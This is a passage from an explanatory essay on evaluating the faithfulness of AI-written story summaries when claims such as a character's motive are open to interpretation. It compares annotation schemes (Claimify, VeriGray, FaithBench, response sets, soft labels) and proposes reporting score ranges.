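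One of the discarded sentences begins "According to CNN" and says that solar power doesn't emit greenhouse gas and could dominate the US electricity grid within ten years. Claimify couldn't resolve whether the forecast came from CNN or from the writer, or which year the ten years started from, so it discarded the whole sentence, including the clear statement about greenhouse gas.

This is a reasonable policy for fact-checking, where a wrong guess about the meaning could lead to a false verdict. In a test on 396 answers by Microsoft Copilot, 99% of Claimify's claims followed from the original text. One competing method did equally well, and another reached only 89%. The brackets are a particularly good idea because they show the annotator which parts the model added.

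The policy fits summaries of fiction less well. The guidelines for the study's human annotators use "This implies that John Smith is a courageous person" as an example of a sentence with nothing to verify, and describe it as an interpretation. Many sentences about fictional characters are interpretations like this one. Claimify would avoid disagreement about them by removing them before anyone judged them, so a summary that got every motive wrong might lose no points. Deciding what counts as verifiable also takes practice. The three annotators who sorted the sentences had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.44 in their first practice round and 0.72 in the main study, after two rounds of discussion.

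Claimify also checks for ambiguity only in the sentence it is splitting. "The top is about to fall at the end of *Inception*" has one clear meaning, so it would pass the second stage and reach the annotators, who would still disagree about it because the film is ambiguous.

### Rewriting the claim

Instead of discarding an ambiguous sentence, a model can repair it and measure how much repair it needed. Subbiah and colleagues call their version of this idea the Ambiguity Rewrite Metric. It works as follows:

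1. A language model receives the story, the summary and one sentence from the summary.
2. The model rewrites anything in the sentence that contradicts the story or that readers could interpret differently, and changes as little as possible. The prompt describes the four types of ambiguity that the researchers had found in STORYSUMM. If the sentence is clear and accurate, or is only commentary on the story, the model repeats it unchanged.
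3. The model can also explain its changes, and a second prompt splits the explanation into separate points.
4. The original and the rewrite are then compared, which gives three signals.

Suppose the model changes "Marta hid the letters out of shame" to "Marta hid the letters". The first signal is that the sentence changed, which marks it as ambiguous or wrong. The second is the edit distance, the number of words someone would have to add, delete or replace to turn one version into the other, which is three here. The third is the number of points in the explanation. This explanation would have one point, that the passage doesn't give Marta's reason.

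The last two signals are crude measures of how far a sentence is from one that everybody could accept. Changing "ashamed" to "flustered" replaces only one word but changes the whole interpretation, while adding the vet's advice to the sentence about the squirrel might take ten words and hardly matter. Subbiah and colleagues also note that the list of points often contains repeats, which inflate the count.

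To test the rewrites, Claude 3.5 Sonnet revised sentences from STORYSUMM. Three annotators then saw each summary with either the original sentence or the rewrite, chosen at random, and judged whether that sentence was faithful. Afterwards they saw the other version and said which was better.

| | Original | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| All three annotators gave the same label | 36% | 57% |
| At least two called the sentence faithful | 20% | 89% |
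| Annotators preferred this version | 23% | 77% |

The rise from 20% to 89% is impressive even for a small sample (the exact percentages are consistent with 44 originals and 47 rewrites). The originals were sentences that the model had chosen to change, so the 20% figure doesn't apply to summaries in general. Some of these sentences probably contained plain errors, which the model corrected.

The rewrites clearly made the sentences more acceptable, but the evidence that they made people agree about what the story supports is weaker. Annotators still split on 20 of the 47 rewrites. They also accepted most of the rewrites, and labels match by chance more often when most of them are the same. If the annotators had only two labels to choose from, the published percentages imply a kappa of at most 0.13 for the originals and 0.24 for the rewrites.

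Subbiah and colleagues also checked whether the model rewrites the right sentences, using their own labels of which ones are subjective. The metric's balanced accuracy was 69%, where guessing would give 50%. Asking Claude directly whether a sentence was objective, with a few examples in the prompt, gave 66%. On F1, averaged over subjective and objective sentences, the direct question scored higher, 0.62 against 0.53. The metric rewrote 341 of the 568 sentences, and its low F1 suggests that the researchers considered many of those objective.

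This test used a prompt that targeted both errors and ambiguity, while the human study's prompt targeted only subjectivity. The number of rewritten sentences varied with the model and prompt, from 203 to 486 across the versions that Subbiah and colleagues tried. Depending on the version, between 36% and 86% of the sentences in the same summaries would therefore count as having a problem.

The method mostly avoids disagreement. If a summary says that the top at the end of *Inception* wobbles and that we don't see whether it falls, those who think the hero is awake and those who think he is dreaming can both accept it. Unlike Claimify, the method keeps the sentence and records what was wrong with it. For *Inception*, the rewrite is also a better summary, because the ending is deliberately ambiguous.

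In Marta's case, the rewrite is arguably worse. "Marta hid the letters" is safe, but it leaves out the summariser's best guess at why she did it, so someone who hasn't read the story will be left wondering. Subbiah and colleagues acknowledge that some people like a summary to include such guesses, and their annotators preferred the original in almost a quarter of cases. Those annotators had just judged whether the sentence was faithful, so people who only want to know what a story is like might choose the original more often.

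The exemption for commentary makes the loss rather arbitrary. The model should keep a sentence saying the story is about love and how it overcomes obstacles, but change one saying Marta acted out of shame. The broader interpretation stays, although the text may support it less.

A better rewrite would often be "Marta hid the letters, perhaps out of shame", which keeps the interpretation and marks it as one. The prompts allow such a sentence but don't require it. If they did, they would also need to limit hedging, because a model could put "perhaps" in front of everything and never be wrong.

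The choice matters more if developers train models on the results. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that evaluation by rewriting could help models learn to reason about implicit meaning. But it could also teach models to leave motives out, just as failing a summary for one rejected sentence could.

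## Protocols that record more than one answer

A grader can leave a disputed sentence such as "Marta hid the letters because she was ashamed" unchanged if annotators may answer something other than "supported" or "unsupported". Descriptive annotation allows for disagreement by keeping every annotator's answer. Other researchers have added labels, let each annotator choose several labels, or proposed panels of experts.

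### Labels between faithful and unfaithful

Ding and colleagues built a dataset called VeriGray around cases like the golfer's green jacket, where the source supports the summary only for readers who know that the jacket means a Masters victory. VeriGray labels such summary sentences "out-dependent", meaning that the source entails them only when combined with world knowledge.

Ding and colleagues define their labels in terms of entailment. D is the source document, E is world knowledge (excluding knowledge of the language), and s is the sentence in question. D ⊨ s means D entails s, and D ∪ E means the source plus world knowledge.

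| Label | Definition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly supported | D ⊨ s, and every event, relation and state in s has an equivalent in D | The sentence restates the source. |
| Implicitly supported | D ⊨ s, but s is not explicitly supported | The sentence follows from the source but doesn't appear there. |
| Contradicting | D ⊨ ¬s | The source rules the sentence out. |
| Out-dependent | D ⊭ s, but D ∪ E ⊨ s | The sentence follows only with the help of outside knowledge. |
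| Fabricated | D ⊭ s, D ⊭ ¬s and D ∪ E ⊭ s | The source doesn't rule the sentence out, but nothing supports it. |

Annotators choose the label using a decision tree. They first ask whether the sentence makes a factual claim, since a sentence like "would you like to learn more?" doesn't. If it does, they ask whether the source supports it. If the source neither supports nor contradicts it, they search the web for the missing knowledge, and anyone who chooses "out-dependent" has to cite a page that supplies it.

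Annotators use the label "ambiguous", which has no branch in the tree, when the tree gives different results for different interpretations of a sentence. For example, one summary said that a chemical plant "was relocated from Xiamen due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The source supports this sentence if 2007 is the year of the protests, but not if it is the year of the move. The annotators then record both labels.

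Two graduate students labelled 2,044 sentences this way. About 74% were faithful, 15% were unfaithful, 9% were out-dependent and fewer than 1% were ambiguous. With only two labels, the share of faithful sentences could have been anywhere from 74% to 83%, depending on how much the annotators knew.

### Where a motive claim ends up

These labels work well for the claim that Marta's letters came from Iceland, because an annotator can cite a page about Reykjavik and choose "out-dependent". The claim that she hid the letters out of shame at not having read them is harder to label, since its wording is clear and no outside fact can settle it.

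The claim states a fact about the story, so it passes the first question. The passage doesn't entail that Marta was ashamed, since she might have hated the letters, but it doesn't entail that she wasn't ashamed either, and no web page will help decide. The claim is therefore labeled "fabricated", along with claims that nobody would defend, such as that Marta hid the letters because the police were looking for them.

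"Ambiguous" is not clearly a better fit for the passage about Marta. Ding and colleagues allow for source documents with several interpretations, but they attribute this class to linguistic ambiguity, and no word or phrase in the passage has two relevant meanings. The low share of ambiguous sentences in VeriGray is also weak evidence of how common they are in fiction, because the published examples come from news reports.

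Another of VeriGray's rules suits news better than fiction. Annotators treat a quotation as reliable if it has a clear source, so a summary may state its content as fact. For example, when Marta tells her mother that she has had a terrible week, a summary could say that Marta's week was terrible, although she may only be making an excuse.

In *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), 11 annotators, most of them specialists, marked the unsupported parts of short summaries. They could label a part "unwanted", but they also had two milder labels. "Benign" is for clearly unsupported additions that readers would accept or welcome because common sense, world knowledge or logic backs them. "Questionable" is for cases where the answer depends on whom you ask.

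Marta's shame fits both of the milder labels. An annotator who thinks the summary clearly added it, but reasonably so, will choose "benign", and one who isn't sure it is an addition will choose "questionable". Ding and colleagues object that these definitions are hard to apply consistently, and the agreement figures support their objection. Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa, was 0.75 for the "consistent" and "unwanted" labels, but fell to 0.58 when "questionable" became a separate category and "benign" counted as consistent. Bao and colleagues take the drop as a sign that borderline cases are subjective and need their own labels. It could equally mean that the annotators understood the labels differently.

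AmbiFC, Glockner and colleagues' 2024 fact-checking dataset, relies on crowd workers instead of formal definitions. According to Ding and colleagues, it covers only linguistic ambiguity, so it wouldn't help with the green jacket or Marta.

Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?*, come closest to describing the problem with Marta. They call a summary ambiguous if it has more than one correct interpretation in light of the source and they lead to opposite verdicts. In one example, Angela Merkel speaks "after US President Donald Trump's comments on climate change and Brexit". This could mean that Trump commented on both subjects, or that Merkel spoke after his comments and after Brexit. Only one of these readings is faithful to the source.

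They distinguish 16 types of ambiguity in three main groups: implicit reasoning, meaning and context. One type of implicit reasoning is an inference that relies on a moral or social value the source doesn't state. To conclude that Marta is ashamed, a reader has to assume that people ought to read their brother's letters and feel bad if they don't. A reader whose family never answers letters may not assume that.

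| Scheme | Likely label for Marta's shame | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| VeriGray | Fabricated | Neither the passage nor any outside fact entails it. |
| FaithBench | Benign or questionable | The choice depends on whether the annotator sees a clear addition. |
| Koupaee and colleagues | Ambiguous | The inference needs a value that the passage doesn't state. |

Professional linguists applied this taxonomy to 770 sentences from meeting summaries and found 131 (17%) ambiguous. That is far more than in VeriGray, partly because Koupaee and colleagues also count as ambiguous sentences that are hard to check because they contain inferences or loose paraphrases. Ding and colleagues would place many of those under "implicitly supported" or "out-dependent", so the measured rate of ambiguity in summaries depends on the definition used.

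Agreement on which sentences were ambiguous was also modest at first, with a kappa of about 0.40. It was about 0.73 in the final data, after two experts had reviewed the annotators' answers. The second figure is weaker evidence that independent readers would flag the same sentences, because the experts had already seen those answers.

Koupaee and colleagues recommend filtering out the ambiguous sentences they found and grading the rest. In *Fact verification* research, *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) similarly puts 159 ambiguous examples in a separate set called GrayFacts. This is better than deleting them, since other people can still study them. But as with themes, a score that leaves out ambiguous cases doesn't show how well a model handles them.

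A model grader can't easily identify ambiguous sentences from variation in its own answers. Koupaee and colleagues had Llama 3 judge each summary 41 times and treated nearly even splits as a sign of ambiguity. This method had a balanced accuracy of 52%, compared with 50% for guessing. A model may give the same answer every time because it has considered only one interpretation, as a person may. Balanced accuracy rose to 71% when the researchers had several copies of the model debate whether a summary was faithful, with half assigned to each side, and then checked whether both sides had made sound arguments.

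### Marking every reasonable label

Most of these schemes require an annotator to pick one label, even when the annotator can see both sides of a claim. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) use the term "rating indeterminacy" for cases where one person may consider several ratings correct. They recommend asking people to mark every rating they find reasonable, and they call the marked ratings a response set.

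To see what a single choice hides, suppose that 100 annotators judge "Marta was ashamed", and 50 choose each label. Two very different groups of people could produce this result:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Find only "supported" reasonable | 50 | 0 |
| Find only "unsupported" reasonable | 50 | 0 |
| Find both reasonable | 0 | 100 |
| Choose "supported" if they must pick one | 50 | 50 |
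| Would accept "supported" | 50 | 100 |

The people in the first group disagree about Marta. Those in the second all agree that the claim could go either way, and half of them happened to choose "supported". In general,

share choosing "supported" = share accepting only "supported" + (share accepting both × f)

where f is the probability that someone who accepts both labels will pick "supported". A researcher who collects single choices observes only the left side of the equation and can't work out the three quantities on the right. Guerdan and colleagues prove that researchers can recover the response sets only if every combination of reasonable labels has an option of its own. For a yes-or-no question, it is enough to add "maybe" and tell annotators to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable.

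That small change could also save money. In their simulations, one rating per item with such an option was as useful for choosing a model grader as three ratings without it.

People and models may break ties differently, which affects the choice of grader. Suppose a model agrees with people about which claims could go either way, but marks those claims "unsupported" while people mark them "supported". The model will look inaccurate even though it shares their view of every claim.

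Guerdan and colleagues tested eight models on judging whether online comments were toxic. Mistral Small ranked first when scored against response sets but seventh when scored against single choices. Claude Sonnet 3.5, which ranked first against single choices, was 30% less consistent with human decisions than Mistral Small. Both models are now old, but the problem with single choices doesn't depend on the model.

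These response sets were partly assumed, because the people who rated the comments had given only single choices. Guerdan and colleagues had to estimate what share of those who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". In an analysis of five graders, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was the best if that share was 20% or less, and Mistral Small was the best if it was 30% or 40%. The study is therefore strong evidence that single choices can't identify the best grader, but weaker evidence about which grader is best. Finding the best grader would require asking people for all the labels they accept.

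*We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (2023), a study of ambiguous sentence pairs, suggests that annotators would often notice when a second label is reasonable. Individual workers could recognise the ambiguity, and it explained much of the variation in their labels. In stories, the second interpretation may be harder to think of. A reader who is sure that Marta is ashamed may mark only "supported" because it hasn't occurred to them that she might have hated the letters.

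A simpler method is to ask annotators whether they feel uncertain. In *VeriTrail* (2025), alpha was 0.38 on claims where at least one annotator had reported uncertainty, lower than on other claims. Asking adds almost no work, and researchers could use the answers to decide which claims to review again. This method will miss claims on which two annotators disagree but both feel confident.

### Keeping everyone's answer

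Another approach is to keep the full distribution of labels. If seven of ten annotators accept a claim, the dataset records 70% instead of "supported". Researchers call this a soft label.

*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) introduced "human label variation", the current name for the variation that such labels preserve. The term covers disagreement between annotators, subjectivity, and questions with several plausible answers. In a talk the same year, Plank explained that "disagreement" suggests two views can't both hold, whereas "variation" allows that they might. Plank distinguishes human label variation from annotation errors, so the term applies to the two readings of Marta but not to a miscount of her letters.

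A soft label doesn't make this distinction by itself, so researchers still need the annotators' explanations.

Huang and Usbeck, in *Collapsing Distance*, apply Plank's argument to research on stories. They could find only five datasets about narratives that include each annotator's labels. In the others, a majority vote had removed the minority readings. They warn that a model with a nearly perfect score on such data may only have learned to repeat the most popular interpretation. In one of their examples, from a dataset of tweets with low agreement about emotion, the label for "Binge watching #revenge im obsessed." is anger, while a model predicted joy. The model's answer counted as an error, but it may well have been right, since the writer was probably enjoying a television series.

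Keeping individual labels also lets researchers check whether the same people tend to agree with each other. In *ARGUS*, Nabhani, Pianzola and colleagues (2026) had seven students decide whether each of 620 posts and comments from a debating forum contained a story. Agreement was fairly low, with a kappa of 0.40. When the researchers grouped the students by how often they agreed, they found two groups with kappas of 0.50 and 0.61.

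Nabhani and colleagues also ranked the students by how readily they called something a story, then split the texts at random into two halves. The ranking was identical in both halves. The researchers conclude that the disagreement reflects stable differences in perspective, not random error.

The stable ranking is good evidence against random error, but it doesn't show that each student had a defensible view of what a story is. A student who called nearly everything a story without reading it would also keep the same rank. The higher agreement within groups is less informative than it looks, because the researchers grouped students who agreed with each other. Agreement would rise somewhat even if the differences between students were accidental, although with 620 texts the increase would probably be small.

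Their analysis would also be useful for judging whether summaries are faithful, although they asked a different question. If one group of annotators accepts only motives that the narrator states and another accepts any likely motive, a researcher could report a score for each group. Users could then rely on the score that matches the standard they prefer. But annotators may divide differently over each character's motives, in which case no stable groups would emerge.

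### Judging the case for an interpretation

A distribution shows how popular an interpretation is, but a popular interpretation can be poorly argued and an unusual one well argued. Hershcovich, Conroy and Bjerring-Hansen (2026), in *From annotation to reasoning*, therefore propose that literary scholars judge a model's interpretation without having to agree with it. Each expert would answer separate questions:

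1. Does the answer contain errors, such as invented evidence or a remark attributed to the wrong person?
2. How well does it connect accurate evidence and relevant context to the interpretation, and how well does it deal with alternatives?
3. How plausible is the interpretation?

Their example is Karen Blixen's story "The Supper at Elsinore". The elderly Madam Bæk reaches Copenhagen after a hard winter journey, and the narrator compares her arrival to entering the "new Jerusalem". The streets described next are ordinary, without the gold and precious stones of the Bible. One scholar might connect the image to her failing health and approaching death. Another might see a gentle joke about an old woman who would inspect heaven as practically as she inspects Copenhagen. Each could find the other's interpretation well supported but less convincing, and both could reject a third that ignores what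 the story says about her.

These two interpretations can both be right, so Hershcovich and colleagues would have experts rate the plausibility of each separately. If only one of the alternatives can be right, each expert would divide 100% among them. For Marta, an expert might give 60% to shame at not having read the letters, 30% to dislike of what she had read, and 10% to something else.

The protocol would keep every expert's ratings and reasons, because an average of 50% for shame could come from two experts who are unsure or from two who are sure but disagree.

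This proposal suits contested claims better than any set of labels, since it separates what experts can check from what they may reasonably disagree about. Nobody has tested it yet, and Hershcovich and colleagues say its reliability needs testing. Experts who dislike an interpretation might be unable to judge the evidence for it fairly. Scholars with the same training may also share blind spots.

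Summaries are also hard to grade this way because they usually state that Marta was ashamed without giving a reason, so the second question has nothing to apply to. The grader would have to ask the model for its evidence, which would make part of the score depend on how well the model argues, or look for the best supporting evidence themselves, which would make that part depend on their own skill.

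Ordinary annotators could do some of this more cheaply. In *From Noise to Nuance*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 101 papers about subjective annotation with qualitative research methods, in which the people who label the texts also develop the labels. They recommend that annotators explain their labels, describe relevant experiences and values, and add labels of their own. If the students in the CEI study could have added a label, someone might have written "resentment" for the sibling who always had to cook. Wan and colleagues also recommend paying annotators for the extra thought, but acknowledge that researchers who need only surface-level labels may not find the extra work worthwhile.

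### Reporting a range

Once annotators have identified the contested claims, a researcher can report a range instead of a single score. Suppose a summary of a novel contains 20 claims. The novel supports 14 and doesn't support two, and informed readers can defend either label for the other four. The score is lowest if all the contested claims fail and highest if they all pass:

lowest score = supported ÷ all = 14 ÷ 20 = 70%

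highest score = (supported + contested) ÷ all = 18 ÷ 20 = 90%

The researcher would report 70% to 90% and list the four contested claims. The midpoint, 80%, would be less useful because a summary with 16 supported claims and four clear errors would get the same score, despite having twice as many clear errors. Leaving out the contested claims would give 14 out of 16, or 87.5%, and hide that a fifth of the claims were open to dispute.

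The range isn't a confidence interval. It won't shrink if more people grade the summary, because the novel will be just as ambiguous. It also doesn't account for annotators' mistakes or the choice of novel.

FaithBench has published enough detail to calculate such ranges for real models. Each summary takes the worst label that it received for any of its parts. The lower figure in this table is the share of summaries with no unsupported parts at all, and the upper figure also includes those whose worst label was "benign" or "questionable":

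| Model | Range of faithful summaries |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34% to 61% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 38% to 56% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16% to 51% |
| Phi-3-mini | 21% to 36% |
| Command-R | 7% to 26% |

The figures are low because Bao and colleagues deliberately chose passages whose summaries were hard for automatic detectors. The range is also wider than it would be for contested claims alone, because it includes "benign" additions, which are clearly unsupported even if readers like them.

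GPT-4o ranks above Command-R however anyone treats the intermediate labels, because its lowest figure is higher than Command-R's highest. The ranges for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap, but GPT-4o is higher at both ends, so it ranks above Claude 3.5 Sonnet under any rule that gives every intermediate summary the same partial credit. GPT-3.5-Turbo ranks above GPT-4o if that credit is less than about 0.4 of a point and below it if the credit is more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks above Phi-3-mini if the credit is more than about a quarter of a point.

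Judging from the percentages, there were only 61 summaries per model, so GPT-3.5-Turbo's lead at the lower end is just two summaries. A complete report would give the range and show how much each end might change with other passages.

### Excuses, small samples and decisions

A developer could misuse the contested label to excuse careless writing. A model that writes vaguely will produce many claims that are faithful on some interpretation, all of which will raise its highest score. Most of the subjective claims in STORYSUMM came from loose paraphrase, not from ambiguity the story's writer intended.

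Researchers can also be too willing to call a sentence ambiguous. Ding and colleagues reviewed a summary sentence from FaithBench about a jet that Turkey had shot down. In the source, Turkey insists that the jet ignored warnings to leave "its airspace", and the summary changes this to "Syrian airspace". All of FaithBench's annotators labelled the sentence unwanted, but Ding and colleagues relabelled it as ambiguous because the answer depends on what "its" refers to. Turkey was surely talking about its own airspace, so the summary is wrong. Koupaee and colleagues exclude ambiguities where the second interpretation is extremely implausible, and under a rule like that the sentence would still have counted as an error.

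Recording whether the ambiguity is in the source or in the summary lets graders count ambiguous wording in the summary against the model. If three of the four contested claims in the 20-claim summary are contested only because of careless wording, the range becomes 70% to 75%. Annotators should also have to write down both interpretations and the evidence for each, which makes it harder to choose "contested" just to avoid a difficult decision.

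Small samples are a more serious problem for distributions. If 30% of informed readers would reject a claim, there is a 34% chance (0.7³) that three annotators will all accept it, hiding the disagreement. A two-to-one split could come from an evenly divided population or a nearly unanimous one. Huang and Usbeck say that soft labels work particularly well when there are enough annotators to estimate the distribution reliably.

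For a claim that divides readers evenly, a researcher would need about 100 annotators to estimate the split to within ten percentage points most of the time. Kim and colleagues paid $200 per reader for FABLES, so 100 annotators would cost $20,000 for one novel. Few research groups will pay that, so exact percentages for book summaries will seldom be reliable.

Estimating the range takes less information, because it depends only on whether a claim is contested, not on how many readers reject it. One careful annotator may be enough to show that a claim is contested, by marking both labels as reasonable and citing a passage for each. A handful of annotators will still miss some interpretations, so the true range may be wider than the one they report.

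Finally, people who use these scores often need a decision. An editor has to publish a summary or send it back, and "70% to 90%" may seem like no answer. Guerdan and colleagues suggest leaving the decision to whoever uses the ratings, because how to resolve an open case depends on the purpose. A forum moderator may want to remove a comment if it is toxic on any reasonable interpretation. An editor of study guides might reject every contested motive, since students may repeat it in an exam, while someone choosing a holiday novel would probably accept them all.

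Often the contested claims won't affect the decision. The summary meets a 60% requirement even if all four contested claims fail, and misses a 95% requirement even if they all pass. The outcome depends on them only if the requirement is between 70% and 90%, and then the editor has to read four claims instead of 20.
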